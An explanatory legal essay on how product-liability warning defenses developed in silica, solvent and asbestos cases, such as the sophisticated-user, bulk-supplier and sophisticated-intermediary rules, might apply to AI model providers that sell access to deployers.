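# Sophisticated-user and bulk-supplier defenses applied to AI model providers

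## The duty to warn and the defenses that shift it to a knowledgeable buyer

American product-liability law requires companies that make and sell a product to warn of its dangers, but they do not always have to warn the people at risk directly. When a knowledgeable buyer stands between the supplier and those people, several related rules may let the supplier leave the warning to the buyer or give none at all. The best known are the sophisticated-user and bulk-supplier defenses, which courts developed largely in cases about industrial materials such as solvents, sand and asbestos. Companies that sell access to AI models now hold a similar position in the supply chain, and the same rules might protect them.

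The AI supply chain starts with a model provider, which develops a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that others can build many different products on. The provider often keeps the model on its own machines and sells access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive the model's output. That customer, the deployer, builds the model into its own product, such as a tutoring app or a tool for sorting insurance claims. The end user interacts with the deployer's product and may never learn whose model it uses. If the product gives dangerous advice, the end user may be harmed, as may a bystander who never used the product. The provider may publish a model card, a document describing the model's training, tests, intended uses and known limits, but end users may never see it.

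Suppose a chemical maker sends solvent by tanker truck to a factory, which pumps it into underground tanks. Workers then draw it off into drums. The maker knows that a spark can ignite the vapor, but a new worker may not. A label on the truck won't warn the workers, so the maker sends the factory a safety data sheet and trusts it to train them. If the vapor explodes and kills someone, a court has to decide whether warning the factory was enough.

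### What the duty to warn requires

A product can be defective in three ways, as the Supreme Court of California explained in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), an asbestos case. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a bottle that explodes, while a design defect is a flaw in the plan itself. A product has a warning defect when it was made as intended but users lack the information they need to handle it safely. Even a "flawlessly designed and produced" product can be defective solely because it lacks a warning, according to case law quoted in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability*, a standard jury instruction. In most states, the duty to warn covers only risks that the supplier knew of or could have known of. The duty falls on every business in the supply chain, including raw-material suppliers.

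The warning must also be adequate. *The Duty to Warn in "Toxic Tort" Litigation* (Maynard and Crisci, 1984) lists five requirements from a New Mexico decision: the warning must describe the scope of the danger, convey how serious the harm could be, be prominent enough to alert a reasonably careful person, indicate what may happen to someone who ignores it, and cover hazards from waste. According to the paper, courts agreed on these requirements but disagreed over whether the warning had to reach the user directly. Under Massachusetts's model jury instructions, *Products Liability Claims* (2025), a seller that discovers a significant risk after the sale may have to warn existing users if it could reasonably identify them and get a usable warning to them.

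Plaintiffs can often bring a failure-to-warn claim on two theories. In negligence, the plaintiff must prove that the supplier was less careful than a prudent supplier would have been. In strict liability, the supplier's care doesn't matter. In California, a seller is liable if a warning was feasible and its absence caused the injury, even if staying silent seemed sensible at the time. The two theories differ less than they seem to, because asking what a supplier could have known is close to asking how it behaved. One federal judge in Wisconsin left the distinction to "those who count angels on the heads of pins", and Chief Justice Marshall (2001) quoted that line in *Hoffman v. Houghton Chemical Corp.*, a Massachusetts case about exploding solvents.

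The defenses, though, can succeed or fail depending on whether the claim is for negligence or strict liability. In *Russo v. Abex* (1987), a federal court in Michigan refused to allow the sophisticated-user defense in strict liability at all, according to a passage reproduced by the Metzger Law Group, a plaintiffs' firm. The court reasoned that the seller must warn every foreseeable user and bears the risk that an employer won't warn its workers. California allows the defense in both negligence and strict liability.

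### Section 388 and its comment n

Much of this law comes from the Restatements of Torts. The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, writes them to set out the rules it finds in American case law. A Restatement is not binding on its own, but courts often adopt its wording.

Section 388 of the Second Restatement (1965) covers anyone who supplies a chattel, meaning a movable thing, for another's use, whether directly or through someone else. The supplier is liable for physical harm if three conditions all hold:

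1. It knows, or has reason to know, that the thing is likely to be dangerous in its intended use.
2. It has no reason to believe that the users will realize this.
3. It fails to take reasonable care to tell them about the danger, or about the facts that create it.

The section protects people whom the supplier should expect to use the thing with the buyer's consent, and people, including bystanders, whom its probable use endangers. The sophisticated-user defense is based on the second condition, which is not met if users can be expected to understand the danger already. The intermediary defenses are based on the third, which is not met if the supplier took reasonable care by telling the buyer.

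Comment n, one of the drafters' explanatory notes to section 388, addresses when a supplier exercises reasonable care by informing the buyer. Giving the buyer all the necessary information is not always enough. The supplier needs "reasonable assurance" that the information will reach the people whose safety depends on it. The drafters described the relevant considerations rather than setting a fixed test.

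One consideration is the buyer's character, so far as the supplier knows it or could find it out. A supplier may ordinarily rely on others to do their part, especially where the law obliges them to. The drafters wrote that "modern life would be intolerable" otherwise. But a supplier may not rely on a buyer with a reputation for carelessness. If the buyer profits from the product's use and the truth about it would put users off, the supplier also has cause to suspect that the buyer will not pass the warning on. A court weighs these doubts along with the severity and likelihood of the potential harm and the burden of warning users directly.

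Under comment n, a supplier may be liable even if it has no practicable chance to inform users in person. Maynard and Crisci, who were arguing for more protection for chemical makers, read this narrowly. They argue that the drafters meant a supplier that cannot speak to users face to face but could still warn them some other way, and did not intend to punish a supplier that can reach users only through the buyer. That reading suits their argument, but it is fair, since a duty that nobody could perform would prevent no accidents.

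*Persons v. Salomon North America* (1990), a California case about ski bindings, illustrates comment n. The manufacturer knew that its bindings might not release properly from untreated thermoplastic boots. It warned a rental shop and explained how to recognize and treat the boots, but it did not warn individual skiers. After a skier fell and the bindings did not release, the court ruled that the manufacturer had met its duty to warn because it had no effective way to warn renters itself, and the shop owed its customers a duty of care and could be held strictly liable if it failed to warn them.

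### The Third Restatement's three factors

The ALI restated the test in 1998, in comment i to section 2 of the Third Restatement's volume on products liability, and meant the substance to stay the same. There is still no general rule, and the standard is reasonableness in the circumstances. Comment i names three factors in particular, which the Supreme Court of California filled out in *Webb*:

- **Gravity of the risk.** The more dangerous the product, the more the supplier may have to do, up to asking the buyer how it warns its own customers.
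- **Likelihood that the intermediary will pass the warning on.** A court judges this by what a reasonable supplier would have known of the buyer's expertise, reputation, incentives and legal duties. A supplier cannot ignore facts suggesting that the warning will not get through.
- **Feasibility of warning users directly.** A company that sells packaged goods can print on the package. A company that fills a tank usually cannot.

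The Utah Supreme Court adopted the same standard in 2021 in *Feasel v. Tracker Marine*, a case about a boat passenger struck by a propeller, as the ALI reported in *The Institute in the Courts* (2022). Because the standard depends so heavily on the facts of each case, these disputes tend to go to juries, and a supplier can seldom be sure in advance that it has met the standard.

### Five rules that overlap

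The **sophisticated-user defense** depends on the injured person's own knowledge. A supplier owes no warning to a user who knows of the danger or who, by training or position, should. California's leading case, *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), involved a certified air-conditioning technician and a common refrigerant. The test in that case is what people in the trade generally know, so a technician who never learned of the danger still loses. But the supplier must show more than a vague awareness of risk. According to decisions collected in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1244. Affirmative Defense* (2023), users must know how severe the injury could be and how to avoid it, to the extent the supplier knows these things, and speculation about a risk does not count as knowledge.

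The **sophisticated-intermediary defense** concerns a supplier whose buyer passes the product on to others. In California, the supplier must have adequately warned the buyer, or have known that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. The supplier must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn downstream users. A buyer's expertise is therefore not enough unless the supplier has some ground for thinking that it will protect those users.

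In Massachusetts, the **bulk-supplier defense** is much the same as the sophisticated-user defense but is confined to goods delivered in bulk. Marshall distinguished a bulk supplier, which has *satisfied* its duty to warn, from a supplier facing a sophisticated user, which never owed one. California courts use the name for a different rule. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), a case about silicone for breast implants, a court held that a raw-material supplier owes consumers no duty if the material is not inherently dangerous, the buyer is sophisticated, manufacturing substantially changes the material, and the supplier has little role in the finished product. The supplier won even though it knew what its silicone was for. The supplier of a highly flammable solvent can qualify for the Massachusetts defense but might well fail California's first condition.

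The **learned-intermediary rule** applies mainly in medicine. The maker of a prescription drug or device generally warns the doctor, who must then tell the patient enough to make an informed choice. Justice Groban noted in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* that doctors are better placed than patients to understand the benefits and risks.

The **component-parts doctrine**, in section 5 of the Third Restatement, covers more than warnings. A company that supplies a part is liable for harm from the finished product only if the part was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the company substantially participated in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. The drafters reasoned that a parts maker cannot follow every product its parts go into. The supplier also need not warn a sophisticated buyer that the part is unsuitable for the buyer's special purpose. But a dangerous part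 sold without an adequate warning is itself defective, so the supplier must still disclose the part's own hazards.

The Supreme Court of Tennessee adopted section 5 in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al.* (2001). The law firm Thompson Coe, in *Component Suppliers*, stresses that section 5 is a rule of liability, not a defense, which affects who must prove what. The firm also reads the drafters' comments as leaving room for a duty to warn where the supplier knows far more about the part's risks than the buyer does. Plaintiffs have already tried a component-parts theory against an upstream AI supplier in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

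| Rule | Whose knowledge counts | What the supplier must prove | Claims it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated user | The injured user's | The user knew, or should have known, the particular danger | Failure to warn |
| Sophisticated intermediary | The buyer's | It warned the buyer, or knew the buyer was or should have been aware of the danger; it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others | Failure to warn; under both theories in California |
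| Bulk supplier (Massachusetts) | The buyer's | Bulk delivery, adequate warnings to the buyer, and actual and reasonable reliance | Failure to warn, in negligence or breach of warranty |
| Bulk supplier (California) | The buyer's | *Artiglio*'s four conditions | Chiefly failure to warn consumers of the finished product |
| Learned intermediary | The prescribing doctor's | It adequately warned the doctor | Failure to warn about prescription drugs and devices |
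| Component parts | The buyer's, where the complaint is that the part did not suit the product | Varies: where section 5 is a rule of liability, the plaintiff must prove a defective part or substantial participation | Claims over the finished product, including its design |

As the last column shows, these rules, apart from the component-parts doctrine, are defenses to warning claims and little else. A California appeals court saw "no logical reason" to apply the sophisticated-user defense to a claim that a refrigerant's design was defective. Under the Massachusetts instructions, a manufacturer cannot escape liability by giving a warning if a slight change in design would have prevented serious harm.

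Courts use inconsistent names for these defenses. The Supreme Court of California called the terminology "notoriously confusing", and Gregory Farkas, a defense lawyer writing in the OACTA Quarterly Review (2021), described "a bewildering number of aliases". Courts in Florida and Texas have used "learned intermediary" in cases that didn't involve doctors, as Utah's court did in the boat case. Delaware and Hawaii cases use "sophisticated purchaser". "Responsible intermediary" has referred to both the bulk-supplier and the sophisticated-user rule. Courts also differ on substance. Farkas noted that Ohio's highest court had never ruled on the sophisticated-user defense under any name, and that lower courts there had split. In a decision published by the New York Courts (2018), an appellate panel treated an employer's knowledge as evidence of whether the manufacturer had met its duty, which is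 typically a question for the jury.

### Why the law lets suppliers rely on buyers

The practical argument is that the buyer, unlike the supplier, can reach the user. Bulk goods arrive in tank trucks or box cars, and the buyer repackages them or mixes them into something else, so a supplier's label rarely reaches the user. One chemical may also have many uses. Toluene, for example, goes into gasoline and printing ink, and acetone goes into nail polish remover. Marshall wrote that warning every end user would be "crushingly" burdensome.

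The buyer also controls the workplace. It hires and trains the workers, sees who has left and who is new, and is required by safety regulations to tell workers about hazardous chemicals. The supplier controls none of this. This part of the argument depends heavily on the employment relationship. The ski-binding case suggests that it can extend to a business and its customers, but there the shop handed over the equipment itself and could inspect every boot.

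The law professor Richard Ausness criticized the resulting law in a 1996 article that the California court cited in *Webb*. He judged that the learned-intermediary rule works in the narrow field of pharmaceuticals, despite the criticism it attracts, but found the sophisticated-user doctrine and the related doctrines for components and bulk goods less satisfactory. Some courts treat the question as one of duty and let suppliers rely on intermediaries, while others balance factors, which gives a supplier little idea beforehand of when reliance is safe. Ausness proposed a general rule allowing suppliers to rely on intermediaries in virtually all cases where warning through one is feasible. This rule would favor suppliers and be far easier to follow than comment n. The difficulty is that some buyers stand to lose business if they pass the warning on, a problem that worried comment n's drafters.

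## How courts applied the defenses to sand, solvents and asbestos

Several of the leading cases involve silica, the mineral that makes up most sand and flint. Silica does little harm in a pile, but casting metal with it or blasting it at steel shatters some of it into particles too small to see. Workers who breathe that dust for years can develop silicosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. The product and the disease vary little between cases, so it is fairly easy to see which other facts changed the result.

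### Early wins for suppliers

In *Goodbar v. Whitehead Bros* (1984), some 132 current and former workers at the Lynchburg Foundry in Virginia claimed that they had contracted silicosis and that the foundry's twelve suppliers of sand and related products should have warned them. For the purposes of the motion, the suppliers conceded that the workers hadn't known of the danger. The federal judge, Kiser, still ruled for the suppliers on the negligence claims without a trial, because he thought no reasonable person could doubt that the foundry knew about silicosis and had every reason to protect its workers.

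Evidence of the foundry's knowledge went back decades. One of its vice presidents attended a 1935 trade meeting that dealt at length with dust and health hazards. Its insurer studied the dust problem in 1955, and workers began using air-supplied respirators at about that time. The foundry x-rayed workers' lungs and spent about a million dollars on dust control between 1974 and 1983. Its safety director testified that he never asked the suppliers about silica because the foundry already knew enough.

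The foundry was much less successful at preventing the disease. A local doctor kept diagnosing new cases through the 1960s, and federal inspectors cited the foundry for excess dust in one of its sheds in 1974. The workers' experts argued that a company with this record was not sophisticated, a conclusion Kiser found "nothing short of amazing". He also thought it didn't matter that the suppliers had never tried to find out what the foundry knew, because they could assume that a large foundry understood silica and would obey the law.

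Kiser then listed seven reasons why the suppliers could not reach the workers themselves:

1. The workforce was large and kept changing, so suppliers would have had to monitor it constantly to know whom to warn.
2. The sand arrived loose, by rail car or truck.
3. Conveyors carried it into storage, so no worker on the casting floor would have seen a warning on a rail car.
4. Only the foundry could provide the continuous training, warnings and cleaning that reduce the risk.
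5. Suppliers had to depend on the foundry to pass on any safety information.
6. Workers would have been confused if twelve suppliers and the foundry had all tried to instruct them.
7. Suppliers could not realistically pressure such a large customer into letting them teach its workers.

Several of these overlap. Most come down to two facts: loose sand cannot carry a label, and the foundry controlled its own plant.

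In the same year, a federal appeals court ruled in *Adams v. Union Carbide Corp* (Krupansky, 1984) for a supplier that had warned the employer in detail. Union Carbide sold General Motors a liquid chemical called TDI, which an Ohio plant used to make car seat cushions. Betty Adams, a worker at the plant, developed asthma and said TDI vapor had caused it. Union Carbide had known since at least 1964 that the vapor could harm the lungs. In 1969 it wrote a safety manual for General Motors and attached eight articles, one of which described employee training as probably a company's most important safety measure. The two companies met again in 1975 to discuss how to reduce workers' exposure. The court held that Union Carbide could rely on General Motors, which had kept its information up to date and owed its workers a safe workplace.

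Judge Weick, dissenting in *Betty Adams, Joseph Adams v. Union Carbide Corporation*, counted only two exchanges between Union Carbide and General Motors in more than six years. Adams testified that General Motors never told her she was working with TDI, and that the chemical had harmed 38 employees at the plant. Weick saw no evidence that Union Carbide had failed to warn the workers *because* it was relying on General Motors, or that it had ever checked how General Motors was protecting them. He thought a jury should decide whether relying on General Motors was reasonable. The majority's approach makes the defense nearly automatic once a supplier has warned a large employer, and later courts have often been stricter.

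A supplier has even won after failing to mention the danger. In *Raymond G. O'Neal v. Celanese Corporation*, Widener (1993) considered the case of a salvage worker who said he had inhaled lead while cutting up old factory machines with a torch. Celanese had sold the factory's contents to his employer under a contract that listed seven hazardous substances but not lead paint. A jury found Celanese liable, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the appeals court agreed. An experienced salvage company would have recognized the paint by its distinctive red-orange color, and the danger arose only because workers burned the paint without proper respirators or ventilation. Widener reasoned that Celanese would have had to become an expert in salvage to warn about that danger.

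### Solvents and the question for the jury

An explosion at Gotham Ink, a Massachusetts ink maker, led the state's highest court to adopt the bulk-supplier defense. In March 1989, a worker, Remolindo Hoffman, was filling a rusty drum with toluene, a flammable solvent that Gotham bought by the tanker load. A static spark ignited the vapor. The blast killed two workers, and OSHA's accident record, *Two employees killed, others injured in drum explosion*, lists 17 more as injured. After nearly six weeks of testimony, a jury found for the suppliers.

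The jury could have found Gotham careless. According to Marshall, it let workers reuse old drums and move them on dollies with wheels that did not conduct electricity, and it had not fully complied with a federal rule on safety training. But the suppliers had sent it warnings about sparks, static and used drums. Gotham also had grounding equipment and held safety meetings, and a bilingual foreman gave the warnings in Portuguese to workers who knew little English. It had written its own safety sheet warning customers about a cleaning fluid made with the same solvents. There was no evidence that the suppliers knew of Gotham's lapses. A supplier can therefore rely on a buyer that turns out to be careless, as long as the supplier had no reason to expect carelessness.

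Marshall called reasonable reliance "fact intensive", so a jury usually decides it. She also corrected the trial judge, who had told jurors to consider whether Gotham was in the "best position" to warn its workers. Courts often use that phrase to justify the defense, and Kiser's reasoning was similar. Marshall thought asking jurors to make this comparison in hindsight would make verdicts unpredictable. Jurors needed to decide only whether the suppliers' reliance was reasonable.

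Juries do not always side with the supplier. In *Tilton v. Union Oil Company of California*, another Massachusetts case described by Green, a worker used a torch to remove the lid of a drum, and a little leftover toluene exploded. His employer had bought the toluene in bulk. The worker won the first trial, but an appeals court set aside the verdict because the supplier was entitled to have the jury hear about the bulk-supplier defense. He won again at the second trial, and the appeals court upheld the judgment.

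### When the injured worker should have known

In *Johnson v. American Standard*, the manufacturer won because it could expect an air-conditioning technician with Johnson's qualifications to know of the danger, whether or not an employer passed on a warning. Johnson heated the pipes of an air conditioner, and refrigerant left inside them released a harmful gas. As the Supreme Court of California later recounted in *Webb*, technicians had generally known of this risk for decades, and the safety sheets used in their training described it. Johnson also held the highest federal certification, which allowed him to work on large commercial systems.

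The court in *Johnson* reasoned that a manufacturer cannot find out which technicians did not read part of the manual or forgot what they had learned. People who present themselves as trained imply that they have the usual knowledge of their trade. The defense therefore works only where members of a trade share common training.

### Why a famous asbestos company was not sophisticated enough

Johns-Manville was the oldest and largest maker of asbestos products in the United States, and an expert for the plaintiffs in *Webb* knew of no American company that understood asbestos better. During the 1970s, a broker, Special Electric, arranged for it to buy crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos. Traces of crocidolite got into Johns-Manville's cement pipe through recycled scrap. William Webb, a warehouse worker and truck driver for another company, handled the dusty pipe, which had no warning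 label, for about ten years. In 2011, doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes.

A jury assigned 18 percent of the fault to Special Electric and 49 percent to Johns-Manville. The trial judge overturned the verdict against Special Electric, reasoning that it had no need to warn such a knowledgeable buyer. The Supreme Court of California disagreed and formally adopted the two-part sophisticated-intermediary test. Under that test, a supplier must have warned the buyer or sold to a knowledgeable one, and it must have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn users.

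On the first part, the evidence conflicted over whether Special Electric had consistently warned Johns-Manville. Johns-Manville knew the general dangers of asbestos, but no evidence showed that it knew how much worse crocidolite was. One expert at the trial put crocidolite's risk at five to ten times that of the common form, and another put it at 500 times. At least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer.

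Special Electric also failed to prove that it had relied on Johns-Manville to warn users. The court accepted that direct proof of reliance may be hard to find decades after a sale, and would have allowed jurors to infer it from the companies' dealings, but the record contained nothing to support that inference. Even if Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville, the jury could have found this unreasonable, because a former employee testified that Johns-Manville had failed to warn its own workers before the mid-1970s.

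The justices held only that the evidence did not entitle Special Electric to win automatically. Special Electric had never asked the jury to consider the defense, and the court thought the company had arguably lost the right to raise it. The justices also expressed no view on how the test applies to a buyer's own employees, the people injured in the foundry and car-seat cases.

*Webb* made the defense harder to win in California. In earlier cases there, suppliers had won simply because they could not reach the users. One had sold sulfuric acid to a company that made drain cleaner, and another had sold a chemical that its buyer repackaged as lighter fluid. After *Webb*, the difficulty of warning users counts in the supplier's favor but does not settle the case.

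Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result but thought the first part of the test too generous to suppliers. She would have required a supplier either to warn its buyer or to know that the buyer was actually aware of the danger, not just that it should have been. Warning a direct customer takes almost no effort, and if every seller may assume that the next company already knows, the warning may never reach anyone. This case supports her concern, because Johns-Manville mined asbestos but not crocidolite, so its reputation was a poor guide to what it knew about this product. She also doubted that suppliers of raw materials are as cut off from users as the majority assumed, given advances in information technology.

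### Rail cars and bags

Maryland's highest court had suggested in 1992 that packaging could change the result. In a passage that Widener quoted, it said a supplier shipping sand by the rail car could reasonably leave the warnings to a knowledgeable factory. But if workers handled the sand in fifty-pound bags, the supplier might have to print a warning on the bags.

The Supreme Court of Texas faced that situation in *Humble Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Gomez* (Hecht, 2004). Raymond Gomez was 18 when he began working for a company that cleaned oilfield tubing by blasting it with flint. Humble, a family business with eight employees, supplied flint in 100-pound bags. The label said that the product might be injurious to health without proper protective equipment. It didn't mention silicosis or death, or say that workers needed a hood with its own air supply. Gomez asked his foreman about the warning,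 and the foreman told him he would be all right in his hood and paper mask. He wore the hood while blasting but not while shoveling up the dust afterward, and he developed silicosis. A jury awarded him about $2 million.

Hecht reasoned that Humble had no duty to warn blasting companies, which had known for decades that silica dust could kill. But workers generally did not know, and their employers often failed to protect them. A 1974 survey of about 400 businesses found their respiratory equipment in "generally deplorable" condition. Humble argued that it could still rely on employers because federal regulations required them to protect their workers. Hecht rejected this argument because employers followed the regulations too inconsistently, and the government enforced them too loosely, for suppliers to expect workers to know the danger.

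Even so, Gomez lost his award in *Humble Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Gomez*. The court treated the duty to warn as one owed by either all flint suppliers or none. It found no evidence on whether suppliers' warnings could generally reach the workers doing the blasting, so it ordered a new trial. The two dissenting justices pointed out that the majority had accepted that an adequate label would have cost Humble little or nothing and would have saved Gomez from injury. They objected that Humble could still avoid liability by showing how the whole industry operated. Their objection is hard to answer, since Gomez had seen the bags and read the label.

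Some defense lawyers criticized the decision for the opposite reason. In *Getting the Sand out of the Eyes of the Law*, Schwartz, Behrens and Crouse (2006) argued for a clear rule that sand suppliers owe no warning to their customers' workers, because employers had known the risks for decades and should bear the cost of their own carelessness through workers' compensation. Behrens later filed a brief in *Webb* for the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. The proposed rule would be easier to apply, but the evidence in Gomez's case suggests that an employer's knowledge alone does little to protect workers.

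Unlabeled bags also mattered in *Rickicki v Borden Chem* (2018), in which New York's Appellate Division, Fourth Department, refused to treat an employer's knowledge as a complete defense. David Rickicki and Michael Crowley worked for Dexter, which used silica to make electronic components, and both developed silicosis. On an earlier appeal in 2009, the court left open whether New York recognized the defense and sent the case back because it was unclear whether Dexter knew that crystalline silica is more dangerous than amorphous silica. The suppliers then gathered evidence that Dexter did know, and the trial judge ruled for them a second time.

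The appeals court reversed that ruling too. There was evidence that the men had handled bags of silica at a time when the bags carried no warnings, and printing warnings on them would have been a minimal burden. The majority also declined to extend the rule that lets drug makers rely on doctors, because an employer's relationship with a worker differs from a doctor's with a patient. Two dissenting judges thought Dexter was better placed to warn its workers, and complained that the court had sent the parties to investigate a question that turned out not to matter. The majority limited its ruling to "the facts of this case", so a New York supplier that delivers by rail car might still win.

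### Dangers from parts added later

Some products become dangerous only after the buyer adds something to them. The US Supreme Court considered such products in *Air and Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), brought by the families of two Navy veterans who developed cancer after exposure to asbestos on ships. The defendants made pumps, turbines and other equipment, and delivered much of it without asbestos, which the Navy later added as insulation or parts. The manufacturers argued that they had no duty to warn about material they had neither made nor sold.

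The Court held, six to three, that a manufacturer must warn if its product *requires* the added part, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realize this. The Court rejected a broader duty to warn of any foreseeable danger, because manufacturers can foresee their products being combined with many others. The dissenters would have made each company responsible only for its own product.

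The Court limited the *DeVries* rule to maritime law, the federal law that governs injuries on ships at sea, so state courts can choose differently. California's highest court had ruled for equipment makers on similar facts in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012).

### A working test

Together, the cases suggest that a supplier should expect to have to establish four points, though no single court applies them in exactly this form.

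- **Specific knowledge.** The buyer must know the particular danger, including how severe it is. General familiarity with asbestos or silica may not be enough if the supplier sold a more dangerous variety.
- **Actual and reasonable reliance.** In California, the supplier needs evidence that it really was counting on the buyer to warn others. Kiser let suppliers assume this of a large foundry. Under either approach, a supplier that learns the buyer isn't warning people is in trouble.
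- **Impractical direct warning.** The defense is strongest when nothing the supplier could print or send would reach the person at risk. It is much weaker when that person handles the supplier's own package.
- **Burden of proof.** California and Massachusetts treat the rule as an affirmative defense, meaning that the supplier must raise and prove it. A supplier that kept no record of its warnings, or of what it knew about the buyer, may therefore lose even if its reliance was sensible at the time.

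## Whether an AI deployer knows enough to carry the warning

A model provider that wants the protection courts gave to some suppliers of solvents and sand would have to argue four things:

1. The deployer knows the specific danger, or the provider has told it.
2. The provider reasonably relies on the deployer to act on that knowledge.
3. Warning end users directly is impractical, or would work less well.
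4. The claim is for failure to warn.

In California, difficulty reaching end users helps a supplier but does not decide the case. The other premises are close to essential. The deployer's knowledge comes first, because a business cannot pass on a warning that it never received and could not have worked out for itself.

### Scholarship on AI supply chains

Few scholars have applied section 388 or the bulk-supplier defense to AI, so the comparisons below with sand, solvent and asbestos cases are analogies rather than rulings about AI. The closest work is by Beatriz Botero Arcila, a professor at Sciences Po Law School. In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the Journal of Tort Law, she starts from the liability of companies that supply raw materials and components. She proposes five factors for courts to consider:

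- the relative expertise of the companies involved
- the stage of development at which safety measures would be most efficient
- the setting in which the system operates
- whether the supplier of an AI component should foresee the specific use and its risks
- how far each company took part in the outcome that caused the harm

Expertise and foreseeability both bear on what a deployer knows, and expertise can favor either side. A medical software company may know far more about drugs than a model provider does, but the provider knows far more about how its model fails.

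Botero Arcila also wrote a report for Mozilla that deals more with proof. As Mozilla summarizes it, companies along the chain would share liability where someone shows fault, with stricter liability in some cases, and claimants would get better access to evidence and a lighter burden of proof. The report analyzes European law, but its concern about evidence applies equally in the United States. A provider has the records of what it tested and told customers, which is a good reason to make it prove that the deployer knew.

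The other main effort is the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project its Council approved in October 2024. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage. Courts have decided too few AI cases to restate, so the reporters, Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, are working out how existing tort law would apply.

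Geistfeld described their progress in 2026 on a law firm's podcast, Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*. A draft goes first to about 60 advisers, then to the Council, then to the membership for a vote. He expected the project to take "easily a decade", though courts may cite drafts sooner. The American Law Institute scheduled an advisers' meeting for October 30, 2026 to discuss a preliminary draft, so it probably won't approve a text soon.

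Geistfeld thinks AI differs from the usual chain in which one company makes a part and another assembles the product. He describes layers, with the foundation model at the bottom, and would set each company's duties by what it can control. Only the developer can choose the data for the model's basic training. A company that fine-tunes the model, or trains it further for a particular job, is responsible for the data it adds. When other companies deploy the model commercially, they are the ones who can monitor its use. Applied to warnings, this approach suggests that a court should not expect a deployer to know about a flaw that only the provider could have found.

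### What a deployer can be expected to know

A provider can easily inform its customers. It can report test results and known weaknesses in a model card and set out forbidden uses in a usage policy, which customers accept when they buy access. Unlike a label on a tank truck, these documents can go straight to the people building the product, and the provider can revise them with little effort.

The deployer also knows things the provider does not. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe how an application developer surrounds a model with its own instructions, safety filters and databases. Each company can usually see and control only the components it manages. The provider of a model used in a pharmacy's software may not know which drug list the software uses, or whether the patients are children. The pharmacy knows both and can test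 the finished product. The court in *O'Neal v. Celanese* reasoned similarly about the salvage company.

European law goes further and requires providers to disclose some information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes what the EU's AI Act requires when a company builds hiring software on another company's model. The model provider must publish a summary and give the software company specified information about the model. If it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it also supplies a standard documentation form. The two companies can agree by contract to share more. The paper still warns of gaps, because everyone downstream, including an employer that has to explain a rejection to an applicant, depends on what the model provider disclosed.

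### What providers know and deployers do not

The provider runs the tests before release, and customers see only the results it shares. Providers have recently become less open with the public. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) reports that developers' scores on Stanford's 100-indicator transparency index fell by an average of 17 points between 2024 and 2025. Many companies still do not share basic facts such as a model's size.

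But a deployer doesn't need all of this information. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 34 of the indicators concern what goes into building a model, such as data, computing power and cost. A pharmacy could warn its patients well without knowing any of that.

Deployers can also run their own tests, which should catch common errors. If a model makes a certain mistake 2 percent of the time, a test of 300 questions has a better than 99 percent chance of producing at least one example. If the mistake occurs once in 100,000 answers, the chance is about 0.3 percent. A deployer therefore has to rely on the provider's much larger testing program to find rare but serious failures.

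Liability may discourage that testing. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan generally favors holding developers liable for negligence but warns that the prospect of lawsuits gives them a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks. Michael Celone and colleagues make a related argument about records of AI incidents, in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026), that a company that works out why its system failed also creates evidence for plaintiffs. A defense that rewards disclosure could offset some of this fear but wouldn't remove it, because a document that defeats a warning claim may help someone else prove that the design was defective.

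Vague warnings are a more serious problem for providers. In *Webb*, the buyer's general knowledge of asbestos was not enough. Many AI products carry a notice that the system can make mistakes, but this is true of every model, so a deployer learns nothing from it about the particular model it is buying.

An experiment in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) suggests that specific figures help. Over 30 rounds, participants decided whether to delegate problems to AI systems, some of which were poor. When they could see accuracy information, they delegated about as often but chose better systems, and their results improved markedly when the share of poor systems was low or medium. They were playing for coins, but businesses buying software face much the same choice.

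A provider could reply that some dangers are common knowledge. Anyone who builds on a language model should know that it sometimes invents facts, just as the technician in *Johnson* should have known the danger of heating refrigerant. This argument works for faults that all language models share, but not for a fault that is unique to one model or unusually common in it.

At least one court has rejected a similar argument, that users generally know not to trust AI output blindly. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes the German ruling, which held Google liable for its AI search summaries. German law does not bind American courts, and the case concerned Google's own product rather than a model it had sold to another business.

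Many deployers also lack the expertise of a large foundry. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues point out in *AI Supply Chains* (2025) that foundation models let companies build AI products without training a model from scratch. A two-person firm can therefore buy the same model as a bank, and the purchase proves little about what either understands. The provider can still satisfy the knowledge premise by warning the small firm clearly. A benchmark score might mean nothing to the firm's staff, but "about one child's dose in 50 will be wrong" would be hard to misunderstand. A provider that says little and later argues that its customer should have known is in a weak position.

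Sometimes neither the model provider nor the deployer knows of a danger at the time of sale. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a company may not realize it has created a risk, and that some risks appear only when several companies' components interact. Neumann and Singh imagine a chatbot that supports employees' mental health. A worker types that they feel overwhelmed, and a database retrieves their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's AI service classifies this as a crisis, the model replies accordingly, and the employer receives a formal report about a moment of stress.

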